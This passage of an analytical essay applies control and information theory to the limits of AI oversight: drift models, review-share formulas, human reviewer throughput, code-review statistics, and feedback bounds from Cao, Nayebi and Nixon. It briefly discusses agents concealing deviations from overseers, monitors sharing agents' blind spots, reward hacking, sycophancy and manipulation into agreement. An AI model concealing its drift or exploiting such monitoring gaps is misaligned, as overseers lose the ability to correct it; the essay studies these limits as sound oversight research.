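The example also shows that an overseer could keep the score on target indefinitely while everything the score doesn't measure drifts. Suppose there are only two weights and the score is their sum. If noise raises one weight by 5 and lowers the other by 5, the score stays the same. The filter can't detect such changes, so its uncertainty about the difference between the weights grows without limit. The steady filter in Perrier's solution therefore doesn't exist unless the noise moves the weights in only one direction. In reality, developers can read every weight exactly but don't know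 how the weights determine behaviour, which the example takes as given.

Perrier considers the objection that language models are too large and too nonlinear for control theory, and replies that the field has methods for uncertain systems. Robust control, for example, keeps a system stable as long as the error in its model stays within stated limits. But Okano and Ishii's theorem shows that no data rate is enough once the growth factor is too uncertain. Perrier's reply is convincing only if the error in the model of an AI agent can be bounded, and that may be harder than designing the controller.

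### Whether alignment drifts

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a loss of alignment over time. They measure alignment by a number τ between 0 and 1, and write its rate of change as

dτ/dt = Φ(T) + τ₀(A + K) − ηΔm.

The term Φ(T) is the improvement from the time T that people spend on safety work. The term τ₀(A + K) is the alignment that a model inherits from its training data, which consists of public human knowledge A and companies' private data K. The remaining term is the drift, in which Δm is the "measurability gap" between what agents can do and what people have the resources to verify, and η sets how fast agents diverge from human intent within that gap.

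Alignment holds steady or improves only if Δm is at most [Φ(T) + τ₀(A + K)]/η. If safety work and inheritance together add 0.02 a month while drift removes 0.03, alignment falls by 0.01 a month, from 0.95 to 0.83 in a year. To stop the fall, people must do more safety work or narrow the gap by a third.

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to save money by using AI to verify AI. If the checker has the same blind spots as the agent, their model multiplies η by a penalty κ, which they assume is much greater than 1. With κ = 5, alignment would drift 2.5 times as fast even if automated checking halved the gap.

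The condition on Δm follows directly from the assumed form of the drift, although it looks like a lower bound on oversight that rises with capability. In this equation, the loss per month doesn't depend on how much alignment has already been lost, so someone who knows the rate could correct for the loss without measuring alignment. The inherited term also grows as A and K accumulate, so the equation allows alignment to improve even while the gap widens. The outcome depends on η and τ₀, and Catalini and colleagues introduce the equation without measured values for either.

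Evidence for this kind of drift would have to show the same system, or successive versions of it, departing further from people's intentions over time. If a model's weights are fixed, its probability of giving a particular answer to the same input doesn't change over time. Drift in a deployed system must therefore come from new kinds of tasks, accumulated memory, retraining or changes in what people want. Developers could look for drift by giving each version the same tests, if people can reliably verify the answers.

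Catalini and colleagues cite three precursors of the crises they fear: the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, the failure of the property company Zillow's automated house purchases in 2021, and the collapse of the Texas power grid the same year. Each shows that risk can build up unnoticed while results look good, but none measures how fast an AI system drifts.

### A capacity for review

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives formulas for how much review an AI system needs. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher. It measures supervision as the share of outputs reviewed. An agent does each task correctly with probability s, and a reviewer catches and corrects a fraction c of the errors in the outputs they check. The probability of error is therefore ε₀ = 1 − s without review and ε₁ = (1 − s)(1 − c) with it. If the reviewer checks a random share B of the outputs, the capacity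 is

C(B) = (1 − B)[1 − H(ε₀)] + B[1 − H(ε₁)],

where H(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε.

Each expression in square brackets is the capacity of a channel that flips a bit with the given probability. The overall capacity is a weighted average of the two because a log records which outputs the reviewer checked. If the agent gets 55% of tasks right and the reviewer catches 65% of errors, an unreviewed output carries 0.007 bits about the correct answer and a reviewed one carries 0.37. With 85% of outputs reviewed, the average is about 0.32 bits.

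These bits measure how much the outputs reveal about the correct answers, not how much information the reviewer sends. Azevedo proves the formula only for reviewers who choose outputs at random, regardless of content or earlier results, and leaves open what an adaptive reviewer could achieve.

A simpler formula gives the share that needs review. The average share of correct outputs after review is s + (1 − s)cB. To reach a target p, the reviewer must check at least

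B = (p − s) / [(1 − s)c].

For a target of 80% and the same agent and reviewer, this is 0.25/0.2925, or about 85%.

Azevedo also turns the capacity into a quality target by requiring C(B) to exceed 1 − H(1 − p). In this example, meeting that condition takes reviewing only 74% of outputs. This lower figure assumes that someone can encode many tasks together with redundancy, as a sender encodes a long message, and use the log to give reviewed outputs more weight when decoding. Without the log, the condition also requires reviewing 85%. A company that ships each output as it stands cannot use this kind of coding, so it needs to review 85%.

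With the target still at 80% and the catch rate at 65%, the required share depends on the agent as follows:

| Tasks the agent gets right | Outputs that need review |
|---|---|
| 40% | Even complete review is not enough |
| 55% | 85% |
| 65% | 66% |
| 75% | 31% |
| 80% or more | None |

In this model, a more competent agent needs less oversight because its errors are unintentional and independent of one another, and become rarer without becoming harder to catch. Azevedo acknowledges that the model assumes a fixed catch rate and agents that do not adapt to the reviewer. If an agent that gets 75% of tasks right makes subtler mistakes and the reviewer catches only 20% of them, the required share rises from 31% to 100%.

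The conclusion also depends on the target accuracy staying the same as the agent takes on more work. Suppose a company gives the 55% agent 100 tasks a week and tolerates 20 errors, which requires about 85 reviews. It then replaces this agent with one that gets 95% of tasks right and assigns it 1,000 tasks a week. If the company still tolerates only 20 errors, the target rises from 80% to 98%, and the company has to review about 920 outputs.

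Good review can also hide how much an agent depends on it, which Azevedo calls "masking". When a reviewer brings the 55% agent up to 80%, a manager who sees only the delivered work may conclude that the agent meets the target unaided. If the manager then stops the reviews, quality falls back to 55%. Azevedo therefore recommends recording the agent's success rate before and after correction, and using the rate before correction to decide how much autonomy it gets.

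The paper also estimates how long a system can run without human intervention. The expected time is

T = [Q − p − gH(W)] / μ,

where Q is the best quality the system can deliver and p is again the target. H(W) is the unpredictability of the workflow in bits, which comes from choices of route, tools and timing. Each bit reduces quality by g, and μ is the rate at which quality drifts downwards. In a reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items, Q is 0.86, the target is 0.75 and complexity takes off 0.046. This leaves a margin of 0.064, which lasts about 5.3 time units at a drift of 0.012 per unit.

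In simulations, halving the drift roughly doubled the time until the margin was used up, as the formula predicts, though the formula overestimated the times by about 20%. The simulations share the formula's assumptions, so they don't test whether real agents drift this way. Under steady drift, doubling the margin doubles the time. If the deviation grew exponentially instead, a margin would run out much sooner. A deviation that started at 0.004 and doubled every time unit would use up the margin of 0.064 in four units, and a margin twice as large would last only one unit longer.

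### How fast people can review

The speed of human reviewers sets another limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated human throughput at 10 bits per second by comparing many kinds of performance. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each carries about one bit because English text is so predictable. A champion who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube takes in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. Their estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, with reading English at 28–45. The figure of 10 is therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude, and a reviewer may take in text several times faster than they can reply to it.

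Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand and walk, and that including them would give a much higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Reviewing is a conscious task, so his criticism gives little reason to expect faster oversight.

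A bigger problem for oversight is that many of these measurements come from experts doing practised tasks with clear rules, often for seconds or minutes. People who judge unfamiliar contracts or code all day are almost certainly slower. A better interface may not help either. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* reports Zheng and Meister's joke that typing through an advanced brain implant may one day be almost as fast as talking on the phone.

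People also find it hard to supervise several agents at once. Meister told Scientific American that the brain can do only one thing at a time. OpenAI reports that its researchers often run several coding agent sessions at once. Each added session leaves less attention for the others, even if the reviewer's total rate stays at 10 bits per second.

Code review offers some of the best data on what happens when output grows faster than the number of reviewers. Developers normally submit a change as a pull request, which others can examine before it becomes part of the software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to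 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If these figures cover the same period, the number of pull requests without any human review grew about ninefold.

The typical human reviewer continued to write comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Routine approvals carry little information, so when their load doubled, the company's reviewers probably supplied far less than twice the information. But compared with other pull requests from the same author in the same month, AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

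It is harder to tell whether the software got worse. Pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their former number, while those that undo earlier changes rose to 1.4 times, so the share of changes that developers undid fell by about a fifth. Quality may have held up, or people may have found fewer of the faults because they reviewed less.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review in open-source AI projects, using 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Other people typically reviewed AI-written requests at a rate about 8 percentage points lower than the rest. This difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

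Some companies have decided that people should not review code at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid human review. It also reports interviews with 24 developers who have heavy review loads, and describes how the volume can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

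People may also become worse reviewers the longer they rely on AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation erodes the skills and attention that oversight requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, but even a modest effect would matter in Azevedo's model. If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 65% to 55%, the agent that gets 55% of tasks right would miss the 80% target even if the reviewer checked every output.

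### An illustration with 30,000 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once. Suppose an overseer is responsible for this many independent agents, and each has one deviation that doubles every hour, a rate invented for illustration. Each agent then needs more than one bit of feedback an hour, so together they need more than 30,000 bits an hour, or about 8.3 bits per second. If the deviations double every six minutes, the total is ten times as high, about 83 bits per second.

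The number of people this takes depends on how they supply the bits. The table gives the minimum number at work at any moment.

| How each person supplies feedback | Deviations double every hour | Deviations double every six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits per second | 1 | 9 |
| 60 yes/no answers an hour, each equally likely | 500 | 5,000 |
| 60 yes/no answers an hour, 99% of them yes | About 6,000 | About 60,000 |

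The first row does not show that one person could supervise 30,000 agents. To send each agent one bit an hour, the person would have to judge an agent every 0.12 seconds. Sending each agent ten bits every ten hours would allow 1.2 seconds per agent, but each agent's deviation would grow about a thousandfold between visits. The overseer must also find out what the deviation is. If this requires reading a 100-word summary per agent every hour, the reading alone would occupy about 210 people at ordinary reading speed.

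The example could also overstate how much oversight is needed. Deviations may not grow exponentially, and if they disappear whenever an agent finishes a task and starts afresh, human feedback may be unnecessary. The agents also may not be independent. If all 30,000 are copies of one model with the same growing fault, and the same correction works for all of them, a little over one bit of feedback an hour is enough for the whole group.

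Interaction between agents can create an unstable mode that no agent has alone. Suppose four agents read one another's work. At each step, an agent keeps half of its own deviation and adds 20% of the deviation of each of the other three. Each agent would be stable alone, because its deviation would halve at every step. But if all four start with the same deviation, it grows by a factor of 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1 per step, which tests on single agents would not reveal.

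The calculation also assumes that the overseer knows how each deviation behaves, that the overseer's messages arrive without errors, and that corrections have the intended effect. If a reviewer misjudges some cases or an agent misinterprets some instructions, the required rate rises. If an agent conceals its deviation, sending it more bits will not help, because the overseer has no accurate correction to send. Hourly corrections are too infrequent to prevent irreversible harm that occurs within minutes.

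Finally, people do not have to do every check themselves. A monitoring program could check all 30,000 agents every second, leaving people to correct the program's own faults. If its only growing fault doubled once a month, people would have to supply a little more than one bit of information a month. The automated reviews that covered 84% of pull requests in the code-review study are a partial example of this approach. But faults that both the monitor and the agents miss would still keep growing.

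## How much feedback it takes to convey what people want

A stable AI system is no use if it is stable around the wrong target. People usually tell the system what they want through feedback, for example by marking one of two answers as better. Each piece of feedback carries limited information about the target, and 4 bits of information cannot resolve 20 bits of uncertainty. Information theory can therefore set a minimum on the feedback needed, but that minimum depends heavily on whether successive pieces of feedback concern the same target.

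### The information in a comparison

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, raters choose between pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. A choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit. If raters also state how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five-point scale, the limit rises to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) allows for human noise and assumes 1–2 bits per comparison, but presents this range as a modelling assumption, without supporting measurements.

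Noise can increase the number of comparisons needed by much more than that. Suppose a rater picks the answer they would prefer on reflection in 75% of comparisons and errs at random in the rest. Each choice then carries at most 0.19 bits, so conveying 20 bits takes at least 106 comparisons instead of 20. Predictable choices also carry little information. If the learner is already 90% sure which answer the rater will pick, even an error-free choice adds only 0.47 bits.

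Ranking several answers at once conveys more information than comparing two, but less than one bit per pair. A ranking of four answers settles six pairs but carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, because some of the six choices follow from the others. All these figures are upper limits on information about anything that influences the rater. If raters tend to favour long answers, some of the bits reflect that habit rather than what people want.

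### A lower bound on error

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, models feedback as a two-stage chain. What a person wants (U) leads to a judgment (H), and the judgment leads to a signal (Y), such as a rating. The context (S), such as the question the AI system answered, is visible to everyone. Each stage has a capacity, which is the most information that can pass through it. By the data processing inequality, the signal can carry no more information about U than the smaller of the two capacities.

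For example, if a person's judgment retains 6 bits of information about what they want and the rating form can transmit 4 bits of that judgment, the rating carries at most 4 bits about what they want. A better form could raise this limit to at most 6 bits. Cao expects that judgment usually has the lower capacity, but measures neither capacity.

The lower bound assumes M equally likely targets, each with its own right action. Losses range from 0 to 1. The right action has a loss of at most ε, and an action that suits a different target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. The learner sees one signal, which carries at most C bits about the target, and must then act. Fano's inequality limits how often the learner can identify the target, and each misidentification costs at least ε + Δ, so the average loss, or risk, satisfies

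risk ≥ (ε + Δ) × [1 − (C + log 2) / log M].

With logarithms to base 2, log 2 is 1. Suppose there are 2²⁰ (about a million) targets and the signal carries 4 bits. The loss is 0 for the right action and 1 for any wrong action. The risk is then at least 1 − (4 + 1)/20, or 0.75. As in the earlier example with 1,024 settings, the true risk can be much higher than this bound. If the signal has only 16 possible values, the risk is above 0.9999.

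Rearranging the formula gives the capacity needed for a chosen risk. Reducing the risk to 0.1 requires a signal that carries at least 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 bits when there are 2²⁰ targets, and at least 35 bits when there are 2⁴⁰. The required capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of targets, so squaring the number of targets roughly doubles the capacity needed.

The floor is much lower when mistakes can be small. Suppose the target is a ranking of ten items and the loss is the share of the 45 pairs that the learner puts in the wrong order. There are about 3.6 million rankings, but two may differ in a single pair, so Δ is only 1/45. With a 4-bit signal, the floor on the risk is then 0.017. A smaller set of rankings that differ more from one another might give a higher floor. Cao defines an "information wall" as the highest floor that any allowed set of targets gives.

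### An upper bound from the same capacity

Cao combines the floor with a ceiling from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a learned rule can do on new cases than on its training data. A learner starts with a probability distribution Q over possible rules, fixed before it sees any data, and training turns this into a distribution P. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two measures how far the data moved the learner. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

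true risk ≤ training risk + √{[KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m},

where both risks are averages over P. With 10,000 examples, a divergence of 100 and δ = 5%, the added term is about 0.07.

Cao then limits the divergence by the capacity of the feedback. Averaged over possible training sets, it is at most

mC + mI(U;S) + ρ + KL(p‖Q).

I(U;S) is the information that the context alone gives about the target, and ρ limits how much information the learner picks up from the training data beyond what concerns the targets. The last term measures how far the starting distribution Q was from p, the average result of training. Developers can reduce ρ by adding noise to training, stopping it early or compressing the learned rule.

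The same C appears in the floor and the ceiling, but together they constrain the true risk only weakly. Because the divergence may grow in proportion to m, more data does not bring the ceiling's added term below √(C/2), where C is in natural units. For 4 bits, or 2.77 natural units, this is 1.18. Since no loss can exceed 1, the ceiling is then uninformative. It can be informative only if C is below about 2.9 bits. The ceiling rises with capacity, while the floor falls, because the theory treats everything a learner takes from its data as possible overfitting. A developer who knows the actual divergence, which may be far smaller than the capacity allows, can still get a useful ceiling from the first formula.

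The floor and the ceiling concern the same risk only if two conditions hold. The training examples must come from the same mixture of equally likely targets, and the training loss must equal the average true loss given each signal. Calculating that average requires knowing how likely each target is given each signal, which developers don't know in practice. Cao also offers a weaker version, in which the true loss only has to stay below α times the observed loss plus β, but someone would then have to establish α and β for the task.

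### Whether more labels help

The number of labels m does not appear in the floor, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot get past it. This is correct in the theorem's setting, where the learner receives one signal about a target and every training label concerns a different, freshly drawn target.

If each customer in a shop wants one of about a million equally likely items and gives the shop assistant only a 4-bit hint, the assistant will bring the wrong item at least 75% of the time. This is true even if the assistant has learned exactly what every hint means from the records of a billion earlier customers, because the next customer still supplies only 4 bits.

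If the same customer keeps coming back for the same item and the noise in each hint is independent, m hints can carry up to mC bits about the target, and the floor becomes 1 − (4m + 1)/20.

| Signals about the same target | Most information they can carry | Floor on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 bits | 0.75 |
| 2 | 8 bits | 0.55 |
| 3 | 12 bits | 0.35 |
| 4 | 16 bits | 0.15 |
| 5 | 20 bits | None |

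The floor disappears after five signals, but five are not always enough. They are enough if each gives a different four digits of the item's 20-digit binary code without error. If every signal gives the same four digits, the other 16 stay unknown no matter how many signals arrive. It also doesn't help if a customer forms one 4-bit judgment and repeats it five times, but Cao excludes this case by assuming a new judgment for each example.

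When the target is fixed, a learner can eventually tell apart two candidate targets that lead to different patterns of feedback, even if each signal carries only a hundredth of a bit. No number of labels can separate candidates that lead to identical feedback.

Human values combine both cases. Someone's dislike of being lied to stays the same from one request to the next, so feedback on many requests adds up. But each request may also contain something new, such as which of several meetings the person wants to move. Suppose a person's lasting values take 20 bits to specify, each request adds 3 new bits, and the person supplies 4 well-chosen bits per request. The one spare bit per request conveys all the lasting values within 20 requests. If each request added 6 new bits instead, 4 bits would be too few, and by Fano's inequality the system would misidentify at least 17% of requests, no matter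 how many earlier requests it had learned from.

Cao's floor therefore fits what is new in each request, or a new user the system knows nothing specific about, but not values that persist, for which the total amount of feedback matters. Values that drift fall in between, because old feedback gradually becomes less relevant.

Cao also suggests that limited capacity may help explain sycophancy, in which models tell users what they want to hear, and reward hacking, in which they exploit flaws in how people score them. Once a learner has extracted all the useful information from the feedback, further training fits whatever other regularities the feedback contains. This is plausible, but sycophancy is weak evidence that capacity is the problem, because raters who reward flattery would teach it whatever the channel's capacity.

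### Agreement on many objectives

Cao considers one learner and one source of feedback. A system that serves many people must deal with many objectives and differing beliefs. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) examines how long people and capable AI systems would need to reach agreement in such a setting. Nayebi published a revised analysis as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

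The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each task has up to D possible states, and under each objective, every state of a task has a score between 0 and 1. The agents have private information about which state is true and may start with different prior beliefs. They exchange messages and update the scores they expect. They succeed if, for every objective, the scores any two agents expect differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. For example, if ε is 0.05, a person who expects a data release to score 0.70 for privacy and an AI system that expects 0.72 already agree on that objective.

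Nayebi proves that some problems require at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication, even if the agents have unlimited computing power and every message arrives intact. The logarithm comes from counting the possible conversations, as the two-agent case shows.

Suppose one agent knows a number x and another knows a number y, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the objective is their average. After a conversation, the first agent knows y only to within a range of width b, and the second knows x only to within a range of width a. The difference between their estimates of the average can then fall anywhere in a range of width (a + b)/2. To keep that difference between −ε and ε in every case, a + b must be at most 4ε. Each possible conversation therefore covers an area of at most 4ε² in the unit square of pairs (x, y), so there must be at least 1/(4ε²) different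 conversations. For ε = 0.01 this is 2,500 conversations, or about 11.3 bits. The agents achieve this minimum if each divides the range from 0 to 1 into 50 equal parts and names the part that contains their number.

If there are M unrelated objectives of this kind, the agents need M times as many bits. The factor N² reflects the number of pairs that have to agree. However, if ten agents want to agree on the average of their ten numbers, nine could send theirs to the tenth, who returns the result. This takes 18 messages, compared with 90 if every agent writes to every other. Averages therefore support a factor closer to N, and a factor of N² would need objectives that no coordinator can summarise so briefly.

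Nayebi proves that the agents can always reach agreement by describing a method with two phases. In the first, the agents take turns announcing their expected scores. As long as they disagree, at least one agent hears something surprising within a number of messages proportional to N, and can rule out some states. Within on the order of N²D messages per objective, the agents' beliefs become consistent with a common prior, a single set of starting beliefs that they could all have shared.

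In the second phase, the agents reason from this common prior. Each agent's estimate then moves like an unbiased random walk with steps of about ε. Since the estimates must stay between 0 and 1, the agents cannot keep changing one another's estimates by this much for long. To keep the total probability of failure below δ, Nayebi allows each objective a failure probability of δ/M, which is why M appears to the third power in the final bound.

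The table shows the main bounds and their values for one objective, two agents, 1,000 states and ε = δ = 0.1, leaving out unknown constant factors. The distance between the agents' prior beliefs, ν, is 0.5 in this example.

| Bound | Communication | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits | 13 |
| Lower bound for a restricted class of methods | Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits | 2,013 |
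| Upper bound | O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages | 1,284,000 |

The restricted class consists of methods that first construct a common prior in a particular way and in which no single bit changes the likelihood of a message by more than a constant factor. For these methods, the lower bound matches the first term of the upper bound if the prior beliefs are far enough apart, but the second term still leaves a large gap between the two bounds. Nayebi proves another lower bound, Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))), for methods that do not push the agents' beliefs much further apart. This adds little to the general lower bound, because ν is at most 1 in that theorem and log(1/ε) is larger than ν when the tolerance ε is small.

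Nayebi concludes from the factor M that nobody can feasibly encode all human values and that people must agree on a short list of objectives instead. But growth in proportion to M is manageable even for quite long lists. In the example with x and y, 1,000 objectives take about 11,300 bits, and the human supplies half of them. A reviewer who gives 60 yes/no answers an hour, each conveying one full bit, could supply that half in about 94 hours.

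The task becomes infeasible when M is enormous. For instance, if 100 yes/no facts describe a state and every state needs its own objective, M is 2¹⁰⁰. The proof also depends on the objectives being unrelated. If 1,000 objectives all follow from ten principles, conveying the principles may be enough.

People might also not have to supply all the bits themselves. Commenters on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a post that summarises Nayebi's results, debated whether a model's initial training on ordinary text already provides them. One argued that the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from, since a short pointer to human values works only if earlier training has resolved the same ambiguity. Another agreed but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, so some bits are much easier to get than others.

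The price difference matters to an overseer because feedback has to supply only the bits that the text doesn't. In Cao's example, if training on text narrowed the million targets to 256 equally likely ones, the floor for a single 4-bit signal would fall from 0.75 to 0.375. However, most of the 10¹⁵ bits describe other things, and one can't tell from the total how many concern what people want.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an AI system does what people want. The condition treats all agents alike, so it holds even if a person adopts the system's mistaken estimate. The model assumes that agents report their estimates truthfully, so it doesn't cover a system that manipulates the person into agreeing.

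### Limited computation and rare states

The bounds so far allow agents to calculate instantly. Nayebi also analyses agents that can only evaluate individual states and draw samples from one another's beliefs, where each step takes longer for a person than for an AI system. The method for these agents still reaches agreement, but its running time contains a term of at least

(40/ε)^(9M²N⁷/(δε)²),

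where δ is the failure probability allowed after the agents have found a common prior. For one objective, two agents and ε = δ = ½, this is 80 to the power of 18,432, a number with about 35,000 digits. A stricter requirement is that an observer should find it hard to distinguish the agents' conversation from one between perfect reasoners. With a loose version of this requirement, Nayebi's estimate rises to about 10 to the power of 10¹³. These figures come from an upper bound for one method. They do not prove that agents with limited computing power need this long, and a better method might be much faster.

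Suppose two agents' beliefs differ by only a small distance ν because they disagree about the probability of a rare state. Methods based on this kind of sampling then need at least on the order of 1/ν samples before the agents exchange any messages. Nayebi constructs cases in which ν shrinks as e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, so the number of samples grows as eᴰ. Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 samples for 10 states and 485 million for 20.

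Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, because limited sampling will miss some rare states where the loss is high. For example, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing a state that occurs once in a million cases. But the theorem concerns how hard it is to find rare differences and does not model a system that exploits them. Before the agents receive private information, if their beliefs are a distance ν apart, their expected scores differ by at most ν/2. They could therefore agree to within ε without noticing the rare state.

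Such a state is dangerous when an average score hides severe harm there. Nayebi's practical advice, which fits this case well, is that overseers should concentrate their tests on the states that matter most for safety instead of covering all states evenly. To do this, they need a way to recognise those states in advance.

### When the sender makes finer distinctions than the receiver

Unlike Cao and Nayebi, Nixon includes a difference in ability between an AI system and a person in the lower bound. Nixon defines "capacity" as the number of memory states in a finite-state controller, a simple machine that changes memory state as it receives observations and chooses actions accordingly. This capacity is unrelated to channel capacity and does not cover knowledge or persuasive skill.

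Two histories of observations belong to the same class for an agent if they give the same probabilities for all future observations under every controller that fits in the agent's memory. An agent with more memory can choose from more controllers, so its classes are at least as fine as those of an agent with less. Nixon compares a sender with many classes to a receiver with fewer. Both face the same history, and each of the receiver's classes consists of one or more of the sender's.

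Suppose the receiver sees only that an agent is handling a payment, while the sender distinguishes five kinds of payment that call for different actions. If the sender can add 2 bits per step, it has four possible messages, so at least two of the five kinds must share one. The receiver will then sometimes take an action the sender didn't intend. In general, confusion is unavoidable if histories in one of the receiver's classes occur and that class contains more than 2ᴿ of the sender's classes, where R is the number of bits per step.

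If the sender has |Q_A| classes and the receiver |Q_B|, the receiver's classes contain |Q_A|/|Q_B| of the sender's on average. This gives the critical rate

R_crit = log₂ |Q_A| − log₂ |Q_B|.

In one of Nixon's test environments, with five states and five possible observations, a sender with 16 memory states has 781 classes and a receiver with one memory state has 289. The critical rate is therefore about 1.43 bits per step. If the sender's number of classes doubled and the receiver's stayed the same, the rate would rise by one bit per step.

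A more capable sender, however, would not raise the required rate in this environment. The sender already distinguishes all 781 possible histories of up to four observations (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625), so additional memory would not help it distinguish any others. In this model, greater capability raises the required rate only while the sender still misses some distinctions in the environment.

Counting classes also gives a misleading rate when some occur much more often than others. If a receiver's class contains four equally likely kinds of payment, identifying the kind takes 2 bits. If one kind makes up 97% of payments and the other three 1% each, it takes only about 0.24 bits on average, provided the sender can encode many payments together. Nixon's calculations for the five-state environment show the same effect. The average number of bits needed to resolve the sender's class is 0.29 per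 step when actions are random and 0.08 when they are nearly optimal, about a nineteenth of 1.43.

The theorem gives 1.43 as the threshold only when all classes occur equally often, so for uneven classes it is a cautious reference value. The amount of distortion below the threshold also depends on how often confusion occurs. Nixon measures distortion as the sum of differences in beliefs, actions and expected value, and states that it cannot fall below c, the smallest difference between any two situations the receiver might confuse. But if confusion occurs in only 1% of steps, the average distortion can be far smaller than c. The counting argument shows that the average has a minimum above zero, but that minimum may be very small.

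In Nixon's experiments, crossing the critical rate did not produce a clean switch from failure to success. In RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot decides which rocks to check and collect, a sender with 40 classes communicated with a receiver with seven. Distortion stayed above 0.73 at rates below the critical 3 bits per step, and fell only to 0.52 at higher rates. Giving the receiver two memory states instead of one reduced the lowest distortion to 0.17, and giving it three reduced it to 0.11, so in this test adding memory helped more than sending extra bits.

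Intermediate agents could pass messages from a very capable sender to a less capable receiver. Nixon proves that the rate needed from end to end is at most the sum of the rates needed for the individual steps when each step must meet a stricter tolerance. For classes that occur equally often, the critical rates of the steps add up to exactly the critical rate of the direct link. A chain can therefore spread the communication across several agents, but it does not reduce the number of distinctions someone has to convey.

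The application to human feedback is much less certain than the theorem. The human receiver would have to resemble a controller with a small memory, and both sides would need to see the same history. The stronger results, which show how to succeed above the threshold, also assume that the receiver's actions do not affect what the sender observes, which is false when an overseer corrects an AI system. Nobody knows how many classes a person or a large language model has, so Nixon calls the predictions for RLHF qualitative and says they give no numerical bound for real systems.

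A more basic problem is that the theorem's messages go from the AI system to a person, whereas in RLHF the person sends feedback to the system. The critical rate concerns how much the system must tell a person about a situation that the person understands in less detail. If the roles are swapped, the critical rate is zero, because the receiver already makes every distinction that the sender makes. The system still has to learn people's preferences, but the formula doesn't count them because they are not part of the shared history. Nixon's theorem is therefore better suited to the explanations and reports that an AI system gives its overseer than to the feedback that the overseer gives the system.

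The critical rate includes distinctions that make no difference to what anyone should do, unlike the variety that Ashby's law requires. Nixon proposes merging classes whose values differ by less than a set tolerance. This could lower the required rate considerably, but Nixon does not settle how to do it for real systems.

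## Learning agents that ask a mentor for help

An overseer can save a lot of work if the agent acts alone in familiar situations and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. The amount of supervision is then the number of questions the mentor answers. Some theorems in learning theory show that this number can grow more slowly than the number of actions, even when a single mistake can do permanent damage.

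### Traps

Most learning algorithms with a guarantee on regret, the shortfall against a comparison policy, try every action often enough to find out which is best. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this fails in environments with traps, which are states where the agent's regret grows in proportion to time whatever it does next.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day as long as it picks action A, but if it ever picks B, it earns nothing from then on. In a second environment, A and B are swapped. The two environments look identical before the first choice, so an agent that starts with A half the time has a 50% chance of losing everything in each. Any other probability raises the risk in one of them. Random exploration only delays the loss. If an agent tries a random action in 1% of steps and one of its ten actions leads to a trap, it will enter the trap after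 about 1,000 steps on average.

Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by returning the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Another solution is to compare the agent only with what was still achievable after its earlier mistakes. By that standard, an agent that wrecks a spacecraft on the first day has no regret from the second day on, since nothing it could do would help. Kosoy notes that none of these approaches is acceptable for spacecraft or surgery unless the agent can learn in a sufficiently accurate simulation. Otherwise the agent needs prior knowledge of what is dangerous, which a mentor can supply.

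### Delegating an action

Kosoy developed this approach in two 2017 posts before the paper. In each round, the agent either acts or hands the choice to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls an "advisor". The mentor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees what the mentor did.

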